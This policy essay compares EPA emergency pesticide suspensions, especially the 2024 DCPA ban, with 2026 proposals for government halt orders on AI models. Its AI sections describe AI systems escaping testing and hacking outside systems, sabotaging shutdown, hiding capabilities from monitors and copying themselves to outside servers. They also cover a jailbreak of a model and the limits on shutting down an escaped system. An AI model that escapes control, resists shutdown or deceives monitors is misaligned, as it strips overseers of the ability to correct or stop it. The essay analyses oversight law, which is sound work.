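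Ferguson and Gray expected perhaps a third of all registrations to disappear, mostly because the tests would cost more than the products were worth. Some of those products would have been harmless. But older pesticides were the most likely to fail modern tests, so the programme probably removed some that might otherwise have needed an emergency order.

This explanation has weaknesses too. EPA already had the power to suspend for missing data when it issued all five emergency orders between 1979 and 1986. A company can also end such a suspension by sending in the studies, whether or not the product is safe. More testing could even have led to more emergencies by uncovering new hazards, as the birth defect studies had for dinoseb.

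EPA can also stop sales through other kinds of orders, and mistaken ones can be costly. AMVAC's parent company sued the government for $25 million over an order to stop selling a chemical, alleging that EPA had issued the order by mistake and taken 15 months to correct the error, according to Courthouse News' *EPA Error Cost It $25 Million, Company Says*.

### What fits the whole gap

People at the time wrote that they feared cost and litigation, but neither explains well why the gap lasted so long. Congress removed most of the cost early on, and EPA could have prepared for the lawsuits. Withdrawals and demands for data continued much longer. Documents show that EPA used both, but it is an inference that they replaced emergency orders.

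The 1988 amendments may connect these explanations. Before then, a registrant facing suspension could expect the government to buy its stock and take it away. Afterwards, it could expect to lose the value of its stock, refund its dealers and pay for most of the disposal, so a voluntary cancellation that gave it several months to sell what it had left became much more attractive. The mevinphos agreement fits this pattern, although neither EPA nor AMVAC is known to have given the amendments as a reason for it. If this is right, the amendments made emergency orders cheaper for the government but also reduced EPA's need to issue them.

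## When a risk known for years counts as an emergency: DCPA in 2024

On 6 August 2024, EPA announced its first emergency suspension in 38 years, covering every product containing DCPA, a weedkiller that AMVAC sold as Dacthal. The agency had received the key study two years earlier and had published its risk assessment more than 14 months earlier. The order had to show that there was no time for a hearing, although EPA expected a hearing to take four months and could have completed one after publishing the assessment.

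### Eleven years from the first demand for data

DCPA had been on the market since 1958. EPA classified it as a possible carcinogen in 1995, and Europe banned it in 2009, according to Sierra Club's *EPA Issues Rare Emergency Ban on Weed-Killing Pesticide* (2024). By 1999 EPA also had indications that it affected the thyroid in rats.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | EPA orders AMVAC to supply more than 20 studies within three years, including one on thyroid hormones before birth |
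| January 2016 | The deadline passes without the thyroid study |
| April 2022 | EPA gives notice that it will suspend DCPA for missing data |
| August 2022 | AMVAC submits the thyroid study |
| 31 May 2023 | EPA publishes its risk assessment |
| 22 August 2023 | The suspension for missing data takes effect |
| 2 November 2023 | EPA lifts it |
| 1 April 2024 | EPA warns farmworkers about DCPA |
| April 2024 | AMVAC tells EPA it has stopped selling its weedkiller |
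| 7 May 2024 | AMVAC proposes its last set of restrictions |
| 2 August 2024 | EPA Administrator Michael Regan signs the emergency order, which EPA announces four days later |

AMVAC was responsible for most of the delay before August 2022. It submitted several studies that EPA found inadequate, and EPA (2022) complained of having to review more than 20 requests to waive the requirements. But EPA also waited six years after the deadline before moving to suspend the product.

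That suspension did little to protect anyone. It covered only the concentrated chemical AMVAC used to make its weedkiller (EPA, 2023). Dealers could still sell weedkiller that AMVAC had already made, and growers could still spray it. EPA lifted the suspension when AMVAC supplied the missing data, although the agency had warned in May of "serious, permanent, and irreversible health risks".

### What the study measured and what EPA inferred

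The thyroid study compared pregnant rats with their fetuses at several daily doses of DCPA, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight:

- At 0.1, the fetuses showed no harmful effect.
- At 1, their levels of two thyroid hormones, T3 and T4, fell.
- At 10, the mothers still showed no harmful effect on the thyroid.

A pregnant woman might therefore take in enough to affect her fetus without any sign of it herself.

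EPA then estimated how much DCPA people took in. As with dinoseb, it wanted a safety margin of at least 100. Since 0.1 was the highest dose with no effect on the fetuses, the safe dose was 0.001. The margins below come from the order in the Federal Register, and the doses follow from them:

| People exposed | Margin | Dose (mg/kg/day) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers mixing, loading or spraying, with the most protection available | 0.065 to 150 | 0.0007 to 1.5 |
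| Workers entering a field on the day of spraying | 0.08 to 5.6 | 0.02 to 1.25 |
| Neighbours at the edge of a field | 0.4 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.25 |

EPA's highest exposure estimate for any worker was 2.42, more than twice the dose that lowered hormone levels in fetal rats. Even with the most protection available, 37 of the 39 mixing, loading and spraying jobs fell short of the margin EPA wanted. The label let workers back into a field after 12 hours, but for most tasks the margin was still too low after 30 days. Spray drift remained a concern more than 300 feet from the field.

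These are calculations rather than measurements, and some are deliberately cautious. The drift estimates, for example, assumed fine droplets and, for spraying from aircraft, a steady ten-mile-an-hour wind blowing towards the neighbours. In other respects EPA was more careful than it had been with dinoseb in 1986. It used a laboratory finding that 15% of DCPA passes through the skin, whereas it had assumed that all of the dinoseb did.

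Other research confirms that people were exposed to DCPA but doesn't show at what dose. The Sierra Club described a 2016 study in which University of California, Berkeley researchers followed teenage girls in the Salinas Valley, a farming area, for a week and found that more than half came into contact with DCPA.

EPA's public statements about the size of the risk are hard to reconcile. EPA (2023) said that some pregnant women could receive 10 to 1,500 times the safe level. In April 2024, and again on the day it announced the order, the agency said four to 20 times, though the order itself relied on the higher estimates. If the safe level was still 0.001, the lower range means a dose of at most 0.02, a fifth of the dose that had no effect on the rats. EPA did not explain the change in either announcement. The new range may reflect more typical working conditions, or the products AMVAC had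 withdrawn by then.

The link to children was a further inference from general research, published between 2000 and 2004, that links disturbed thyroid hormones before birth to low birth weight, lower IQ and poorer motor skills. The order cited no study of children whose mothers had worked with DCPA.

AMVAC's parent company, American Vanguard, objected that EPA had acted on a single rodent study and on potential harm rather than "an actual, reported harm". The first point is partly fair. Other studies had found thyroid effects in rats, but EPA relied mainly on this one for the finding that the fetus was much more sensitive. The second is weak because reports would be unlikely even if children had been harmed. The damage might not be obvious at birth, and a family would have no reason to blame a child's learning difficulties on a weedkiller.

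### Meeting the earlier rulings

EPA organised its findings around the five factors from the 2,4,5-T case:

| Factor | EPA's finding |
|---|---|
| Seriousness of the harm | Even a brief hormone change at a critical stage could affect a child for life |
| Immediacy | Growers used DCPA all year on some crops, so harmful exposure was probably already happening |
| Probability | The fetuses of exposed women were at "significant risk", despite AMVAC's voluntary steps |
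| Benefits of continued use | High for a few crops, but with almost no effect on consumers |
| Information available | The thyroid study, the exposure assessment and a national study of benefits |

EPA's case was weakest on probability. The order doesn't estimate how many pregnant women worked with DCPA or lived near treated fields, whereas EPA had at least estimated how many women applied dinoseb. Still, the evidence was better than in 1979, when EPA had to infer from the miscarriages themselves that women had taken in TCDD.

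The study of benefits answered *Love v. Thomas*, the dinoseb ruling. This time EPA examined every registered use as far as it had information, and consulted the Department of Agriculture and a report by University of California researchers:

| Crop | Benefit | What growers stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bok choy, collards, kale | High | Up to 20% of gross revenue |
| Green onions and leeks in California | High | Lower yields and more hand-weeding (no figure) |
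| Broccoli, cabbage, cauliflower and Brussels sprouts grown from seed | Medium | $40 an acre, or more than $700 if growers could not hire enough weeders |
| The same crops grown from transplants | Low | Little or nothing |
| Dry bulb onions and shallots | Low | Little or nothing, since another weedkiller worked as well |
| Strawberries and other registered crops | Low | Little, since few growers used DCPA |

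Growers used only about 84,000 pounds of DCPA a year nationwide, according to EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate*. They had used more than 100 times as much dinoseb. Even on broccoli, where DCPA use was most widespread, they treated only about 14% of the acreage.

EPA stressed that shoppers would hardly notice the ban, because growers sell these vegetables on an international market and could not raise prices to cover their higher costs. Growers would therefore bear almost the whole loss, and EPA accepted that some might stop growing the crops, but it never added up their total losses. A court would probably still have upheld this part of the order. The problem in *Love* was that EPA had left out growers' losses, and here it named the groups likely to suffer most and explained why.

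### AMVAC's promise to stop selling

By the time EPA acted, AMVAC said it had already stopped selling its weedkiller. If so, an emergency order might seem unnecessary.

EPA gave several reasons for not relying on the promise. The agency could not check whether AMVAC was keeping the promise, and FIFRA gave the agency no way to enforce it. AMVAC had promised to stop only until EPA approved a new label, and could start again at any time. The promise also did nothing about weedkiller growers had already bought, and neither EPA nor AMVAC knew how much they had. Growers could lawfully spray it under the old label, without the restrictions AMVAC was now offering.

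Sales had apparently stopped, so old stock was the main remaining source of exposure, and EPA banned its use too. The agency was also following its 1991 policy, which normally bars people from selling or using up a cancelled pesticide that raises safety concerns unless the benefits of doing so outweigh the risks.

EPA and AMVAC came closer to agreeing on a new label than the order's language suggests. In April and May 2024, AMVAC offered to limit DCPA to radishes and leafy cabbage-family crops in California and Arizona, require a 200-foot buffer between spraying and homes, and ban spraying over transplanted crops. EPA accepted that these changes would address the risks to neighbours and to workers entering fields after spraying, leaving only the risks to people who mixed, loaded and sprayed the product.

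For them, AMVAC proposed spraying only in narrow bands along the rows, which raised the margins to between 32 and 41. It also proposed a daily limit on how much each person could handle, which brought the margin to 98, just short of 100. EPA rejected the daily limit because nobody would record how much each worker handled, and because people who cleaned or repaired the equipment would also be exposed.

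The most debatable part of the order is EPA's conclusion that no practicable restrictions would remove the imminent hazard. At a margin of 32, a worker receives about three times the dose EPA considered safe, but only about a thirtieth of the dose that had no effect on the rats. EPA may have been right to refuse a permanent licence on those terms, but that exposure is far below the doses it used to justify an emergency. EPA also seems to have applied its standard inconsistently. It accepted the 200-foot buffer because it gave neighbours a margin of at least 30, without explaining why they needed less protection than workers, for whom it required a margin of 100.

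Even so, a better label would not have changed the instructions on containers already in growers' sheds. EPA could have suspended the old product and kept negotiating over a new one, but it would still have needed an order to stop people using the stock they had.

### Does the delay show that there was no emergency?

The case against EPA is based on its own timeline. By the end of May 2023, the agency had the thyroid study, the exposure estimates and the analysis of benefits. If it had given notice of an ordinary suspension in June, it would have reached a decision in October by its own four-month estimate, ten months before the emergency order.

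EPA had another chance to begin an ordinary suspension on 1 April 2024, when it warned farmworkers about DCPA and listed both ordinary and emergency suspension among its options (EPA 2024). A four-month hearing starting that day would have ended around 1 August, and Regan signed the emergency order on 2 August. AMVAC would have had its hearing before the ban, and the ban would have started at about the same time as it did.

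Farmworker and health groups complained about the delay for the opposite reason. The Environmental Working Group (2024) said the April warning merely restated what EPA had found the previous May. On 14 May, nine organisations asked EPA for an emergency suspension (Center for Food Safety, *DCPA Warning and Suspension/Cancellation*, 2024). They argued that warnings put the burden on "those with the least power" and that each season's use put thousands of farmworkers and their families at risk.

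The argument for suspending DCPA fits the legal test better than the objection that EPA had known of the danger for years, because the test concerns harm during the months a hearing would take. EPA's failure to protect others in 2023 did not make DCPA any safer for a woman who became pregnant in July 2024. Leaving it in use to penalize EPA for its slowness would have put her at risk.

In the dinoseb case, Kozinski did count EPA's delay against it, but the growers who sued would not spray until spring. California growers sprayed DCPA every month, so exposure would have continued during any hearing. Harvey had also upheld the 1979 order even though most of the animal evidence had been available a year earlier.

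But if EPA's own delay never counts against its claim of an emergency, the agency can avoid holding a hearing before almost any suspension. It can negotiate for as long as it likes, then announce that the next four months of use are too dangerous. For a pesticide used all year, the only real limits are how serious and how likely the harm is.

EPA preferred to negotiate partly because a contested cancellation could take years, and a deal might have protected people sooner. A suspension hearing might also have run well past four months. AMVAC's hearing over the missing data took about a year, although FIFRA allows only 75 days unless the parties agree to more. But the talks achieved little before April 2024. AMVAC gave up a powder version of DCPA and agreed to end use on turf, where hardly anyone was using it. Farmworkers still had the 12-hour rule that EPA had found inadequate in May 2023.

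On balance, the delay does not disprove the emergency, but it weakens EPA's excuse for acting without a hearing. It also suggests that officials did not treat the danger as urgent for most of that time, which a judge could fairly consider in deciding how likely and serious the harm was. The best remedy for a late order is a prompt hearing after it takes effect, which FIFRA offered AMVAC.

### How the registrations ended

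AMVAC is not known to have asked for it or gone to court. On 19 August 2024, 13 days after the announcement, it told EPA that it would give up its remaining registrations, according to EPA (2024). American Vanguard said it still questioned EPA's conclusions but thought cancellation was "the best course of action". It complained that EPA had not allowed time for further studies that might have eased the concerns. AMVAC had delivered the thyroid study more than six years late, which weakens that complaint.

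A registrant can ask for cancellation at any time, but EPA must invite public comments before approving it. EPA received three comments and thought none required further review. The cancellation took effect on 23 October, according to EPA's *Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate (DCPA); Final Cancellation Order for Pesticide Registrations* (2024). This was within the 90 days EPA had to issue a notice of intent to cancel, so it no longer needed to prepare a contested case. No judge examined the thyroid study, the exposure estimates or the claim that there was no time for a hearing.

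The final order kept the ban on using old stock. The Oregon Department of Agriculture told the state's growers in *EPA Cancels All Registrations of Pesticides Containing Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate (DCPA)* (2024) that AMVAC had started collecting this stock in September. In October EPA (2024) promised more information about any remaining stocks "in the coming months". Its question-and-answer page, last updated in December 2025, still contained the same promise.

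The legal limits on DCPA residues in food also remained in place at that time. EPA had found no risk from eating treated crops but had identified a possible risk from drinking water near where growers had used DCPA. The agency normally starts to remove such limits once it has cancelled every product and importers no longer need the limits. American Vanguard said it would cancel its registrations in other countries too, and Australia banned DCPA soon after the United States, citing the same rat study, according to the legal marketing site Drugwatch.

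## Emergency halt orders in the AI proposals of 2026

On 12 June 2026, customers lost access to two of Anthropic's AI models because the Commerce Department had placed them under export controls. The Department lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The government had halted the models with a power meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers.

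A month later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so state laws and general statutes governed the technology (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

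Six proposals that bear on stopping AI systems emerged between July and November, three of them as bill text.

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The printed text is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had probably drafted it before OpenAI's disclosure.

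Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July with four cosponsors. They took its core from a 269-page discussion draft that had come out seven weeks earlier, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. (The printed bill has "10✖26", evidently a misprint.)

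On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company had been showing to congressional offices. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that the 37-page draft never names Anthropic, but the company has confirmed that it was circulating the text. Under the bill, a federal judge, rather than an agency, would decide whether to suspend a model.

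The other three proposals are harder to compare with FIFRA:

- Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were drafting a bill in September. They had not released the text, though AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on it, according to Semafor. Cruz described its subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats".
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would let the government block risky training. It would also make labs wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
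- California's governor, Gavin Newsom, set a deadline of 16 November for a study of a kill switch for frontier AI, according to Rijo's site, PPC Land. The state's recommendations followed on 18 November.

Unlike a halt order, Amodei's waiting period would presumably apply to every much stronger model, without a finding that the model was dangerous. It would also leave time for a hearing as short as the one on aldrin and dieldrin.

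### The answers side by side

The table covers the three proposals with public bill text and compares them with FIFRA's emergency suspension.

| | FIFRA | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that triggers an order | Serious harm is substantially likely during the suspension hearing | A "covered incident" has occurred | An "imminent catastrophic risk": over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
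| Who decides | EPA | DHS | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Hearing or judge first? | No | No | Notice and a chance to respond, unless the risk is too imminent | Yes, a judge |
| How long it lasts | Until cancellation is decided, if EPA starts that case within 90 days | No limit | 45 days at most, then 90 days at a time | 45 days at first |
| Review afterwards | Expedited hearing; district court at once | Petition to DHS within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Expedited hearing; district court only after a final order | The judge has already ruled |
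| Must anyone weigh benefits? | Yes | No, but the action must be proportionate | No | The judge must consider the harm an order would do |
| Slower ordinary tier? | Yes, ordinary suspension | No | Partly: the same order, with notice first | Every case goes to the judge |

### Acting on an incident or on a risk

The news article on Lieu's site describes the Kill Switch Act as a power over AI systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". The bill text is different. DHS can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", and the incident must have happened outside testing. There are four kinds:

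- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

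Only the second kind requires harm. The fourth, read literally, could cover a coding assistant that ignored its instructions and rewrote the wrong file. The main limit on DHS would be that its order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

The exclusion for testing might cause problems in a case like OpenAI's, where the models escaped from a test. The bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) as taking place in a controlled environment, and a model that has escaped is no longer in one. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so a company could argue that the whole episode was part of a test.

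Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk can count as catastrophic before any harm has occurred. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. An *imminent* catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending".

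In that definition, "imminent" describes the risk rather than the harm, so a model that might help someone build a weapon in two years arguably presents an imminent risk today. As Judge Harvey defined it in 1979, FIFRA's emergency test requires a substantial likelihood of serious harm within the few months a hearing takes. The FRONTIER Act sets no time period and no comparable level of probability, so courts would probably have to supply both, as they did for pesticides.

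Anthropic's draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The risk has to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Two invented cases show how much the triggers matter. In the first, a model already on the market copies itself to outside servers without permission and causes $5 million in damage before its developer stops it. In the second, a week before a company plans to release a model, tests show that it can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, using steps that are not public.

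| | Escaped model, $5 million of damage | Unreleased model that could help make a virus |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS can act at once | DHS cannot act, because nothing has happened outside testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce can act only if a single further incident could pass the threshold | Commerce can act, and probably has time to give notice |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce must persuade a judge that harm above the threshold is imminent | Commerce can ask a judge to block the release |

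The Kill Switch Act would therefore be most useful after a small accident, and would not help if testers found a danger before an accident. The other two proposals might not allow an order even after a model escaped its developer's control, since the escape could create too small a risk.

### A petition that does not pause the order

Suppose DHS orders a shutdown under the Kill Switch Act on 1 March:

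| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect |
| 3 March | Last day to petition DHS to reconsider |
| 8 March | DHS must answer a petition filed on 3 March. If it does not, the petition fails |
| 30 April | Last day to go to the federal appeals court in Washington |

The shutdown continues throughout. It has no end date, and DHS never has to renew its finding.

FIFRA also keeps an emergency ban in force while the registrant contests it, but the bill is unusual in the recourse it gives the company. A pesticide company can demand a hearing with witnesses, while an AI company could only ask DHS to reconsider its own shutdown order, and DHS could deny the request by not responding. The bill does not require DHS to show the company its evidence, though DHS would have to send Congress a report on the determination behind the order.

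The choice of court makes this worse. Challenges to emergency pesticide orders go to district courts, which can hear witnesses. The Kill Switch Act sends challenges to halt orders straight to an appeals court, which normally works from a written record. If DHS had ignored the petition, that record might contain little besides the order and the company's objections. The bill sets neither a standard of review nor a deadline for the court. General federal law on agency decisions would presumably supply the standard, and it lets a court pause an order while reviewing it.

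A company would have stronger rights over a fine than over the shutdown, because DHS would have to offer a hearing before fining it for disobeying an emergency order. That fine could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The FRONTIER Act caps the fine for disobeying an order at $10 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. A person who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, could also face ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

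### Forty-five days without a court

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to FIFRA's split between ordinary and emergency suspension. Commerce would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, Commerce would normally have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If the risk was too imminent for that, Commerce could issue the order at once, but would have to explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

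Acting without notice would therefore require an additional finding, as it does under FIFRA. But even with notice, the bill provides much less procedural protection than an ordinary FIFRA suspension. It sets no minimum notice period, and the opportunity to be heard could be limited to sending a letter. The full hearing comes after the order, whether or not notice is given.

The developer has ten days to request that hearing, and Commerce must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. If the developer applied on day 10, the decision could come as late as day 40, and the provisional order would lapse on day 45 unless Commerce had replaced it with a final one. If the developer applied on day 1, the decision would be due by day 31, and the order would lapse a week after the decision, by day 38. FIFRA sets no such overall limit.

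Commerce, rather than the developer, would also bear the burden of proof. It would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports its order and give the developer all the information it relied on.

The developer loses immediate access to a court. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review or pause a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one. Nor-Am, the maker of mercury fungicides, faced the same obstacle in 1970, and Congress removed it for pesticides two years later. If Commerce let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, it seems no court would ever review it. The bill does stop Commerce from issuing successive provisional orders on the same facts.

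A final order lasts 90 days. Commerce can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point, so an order could not continue by default the way the dinoseb ban did. Commerce can issue a final order if nobody applied for a hearing or if it has ruled on an application, but the bill does not cover a developer that applies and then withdraws, as all four dinoseb companies did. Commerce could presumably rule on the application anyway.

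The federal district court in Washington can review an order once it is final, under the same "arbitrary, capricious" standard that courts apply to emergency pesticide bans. The court could also "limit" an order rather than only pausing it, an option Judge Redden lacked in the dinoseb case.

### A judge who decides first

Judge Harvey compared an emergency suspension to a temporary restraining order, and Anthropic's draft would make AI halt orders work that way in practice. Commerce would have to petition the federal district court in Washington for the order instead of issuing it itself, and would have to make its own case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings.

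*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the judge would also decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. This is a larger change than the order of the steps. Under Anthropic's rule, Harvey would have decided the case on his own doubts about the 2,4,5-T ban, and foresters would probably have sprayed that spring.

The speed of a halt would then depend on how quickly Commerce could prepare its evidence and a judge could understand it. Judge Harvey took five weeks to rule on Dow's lawsuit, but the ban was in force while he considered it. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until the judge ruled, unless the judge granted an interim order.

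Hashim attributes the design to Anthropic's experience of "a capricious executive branch". The draft would bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which expressly includes the President, but it applies only to action taken wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause might not have prevented the June export controls if Commerce imposed them because of some other national security concern.

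### Whether anyone has to weigh the benefits

None of the AI proposals copies FIFRA's requirement to weigh benefits against risks before issuing an order. EPA lost the dinoseb case over that requirement.

The FRONTIER Act does include a risk-benefit test, but outside evaluators would apply it. The largest developers would have to hire licensed evaluators to judge whether their precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator who found that they were not, and that the failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk, would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But the Secretary's own finding concerns only the risk. A hospital that depended on a suspended model would be very unlikely to win by showing that Commerce had ignored its losses, because the bill does not make those losses a factor.

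The Kill Switch Act requires DHS to consider whether shutdown measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but only when it writes general rules for companies. For an individual order, the proportionality requirement might lead DHS to consider users, but the text mentions them only to require that the company tell them about the order where practicable.

Under Anthropic's draft, the judge must consider the harm an order would cause "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". The draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected to this omission. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since Commerce has to prove a risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage to get an order.

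### How far an order reaches

EPA has issued emergency orders that covered only some uses of a chemical, and the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce do much the same with AI. An order could cover development, release or a company's internal use, and could apply only to certain customers, purposes or means of access. It could also let a model stay available as long as it had particular safeguards. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. A developer could apply at any time to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

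Under the bill, unless Commerce decides otherwise, an order also covers any version made by altering the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's output. With 2,4,5-T, EPA needed a separate order to cover silvex, a closely related herbicide.

However, the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and was running the model independently. EPA, by contrast, can stop anyone from using existing stocks of a pesticide.

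California's recommendations matter because states might also want to issue their own halt orders. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It does not mention shutdown orders in that list, and the clause that makes Commerce's power exclusive refers only to federal bodies. A state halt power might therefore survive, although a developer could argue that it conflicted with the federal scheme. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

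### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the six is known to have become law by early December. The two House bills had sponsors from both parties. Lieu called for Congress to get his bill "across the finish line this year" in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), which his office posted on 6 August.

Semafor reported in September that the senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week. In mid-October, The News International still described it as a draft.

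Anthropic's draft had no sponsor or bill number when it leaked, and its findings section was empty. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the draft translated the company's June policy framework into legislative language. The draft left out Amodei's newer ideas about pacing AI development, partly because Anthropic was still working out whether it could put them into policy language. Amodei's November essay developed those ideas further, but as an outline rather than a bill. California's recommendations would also need legislation or some existing legal power before the state could order anyone to stop.

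## Does the two-tier design carry over to AI?

The argument for a two-tier halt power like FIFRA's, with its ordinary and emergency suspensions, has four premises:

1. Some harms arrive before even a quick hearing can end.
2. Fast decisions are wrong more often, so a fuller look at the evidence must follow soon.
3. A stricter finding for the faster tier restrains its use.
4. A temporary order stays temporary.

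If premise 1 is false, the government can always hold the hearing before it acts and needs no emergency tier. If premise 1 is true but the other premises are false, the emergency tier can become a routine way to ban things permanently.

The comparisons below between pesticides and AI are inferences from the two records. Writers on AI have used other parallels. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares the proposals with emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants.

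### The halt of June 2026

The most useful AI case is the export control order against Anthropic. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few cyber defence partners. Three days later Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

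Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes something much less serious. The researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

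The government did not publish its reasons or say what Anthropic had to do to end the halt, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out. Bloomberg obtained the letter four days later. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence uses in a few countries, but it covered every foreign national and named no such use.

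### Can harm outrun a hearing?

Some pesticides can clearly do serious harm before a suspension hearing ends. EPA's scientists thought one exposure to dinoseb might damage a fetus, and the faster of the two suspension hearings in the 1970s took 60 days. A model that is helping attackers break into networks could also do a lot of damage in 60 days.

But AI harm may not fit this timetable. Some of it could be over in hours, before any official signs an order. Other harm may not begin until a training run ends months later, which leaves time for a hearing. An emergency order is most useful for harm that has started and will continue for days or weeks.

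An order also has to work. Anthropic obeyed within hours, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped system if the company did not cooperate. Officials might not know where the system was running, and backup power kept data centres going in two recent cases when the grid connection failed. An escaped model may keep acting after the order, whereas stored dinoseb does nothing until someone sprays it. For the fastest harms, the developer's own ability to shut a system down probably matters more than the government's procedure.

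### Will anyone take the fuller look?

EPA's emergency orders show that acting quickly leaves gaps in the analysis. In 1979 EPA skipped outside review of its miscarriage study, and in 1986 it gave its economists two weeks to assess nearly a hundred crops. These gaps don't prove that fast orders are wrong more often, because no later hearing on any of EPA's emergency orders reached a decision.

The evidence in the June case is also still disputed. Anthropic had a reason to play down the jailbreak, and the government had a reason to defend its order. A separate dispute shows why someone outside the executive should examine the evidence. In February and March 2026, the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California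 called the record the government submitted to justify this "slim".

Premise 2 is weak because the later hearing may never take place. There is no known hearing on the June evidence. Anthropic instead worked with the government and trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and more joint research. Commerce's own AI testing centre examined the safeguards, so there was a second review, but Anthropic and the government conducted it while they were negotiating.

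A halted developer has good reasons to bargain rather than request a hearing, because it loses revenue every day and will need the government's goodwill for its next model. AMVAC likewise gave up the pesticide DCPA without a hearing. A right to request a hearing is therefore not enough to ensure that someone independent reviews the agency's evidence. The law could require the agency to present that evidence to an independent officer by a fixed date, whether or not the developer asks.

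### Does the stricter finding restrain anyone?

EPA has used the emergency tier, which Congress meant for exceptional cases, more than the ordinary one. It issued only six emergency orders in 45 years, but it is known to have completed only two ordinary suspension hearings, both in the 1970s, so the small number of emergency orders is weak evidence of restraint.

The two findings can be almost the same for a weedkiller that growers use all year. The same can be true for most AI models on the market, because they are in use every day. The findings differ much more for a model still in training.

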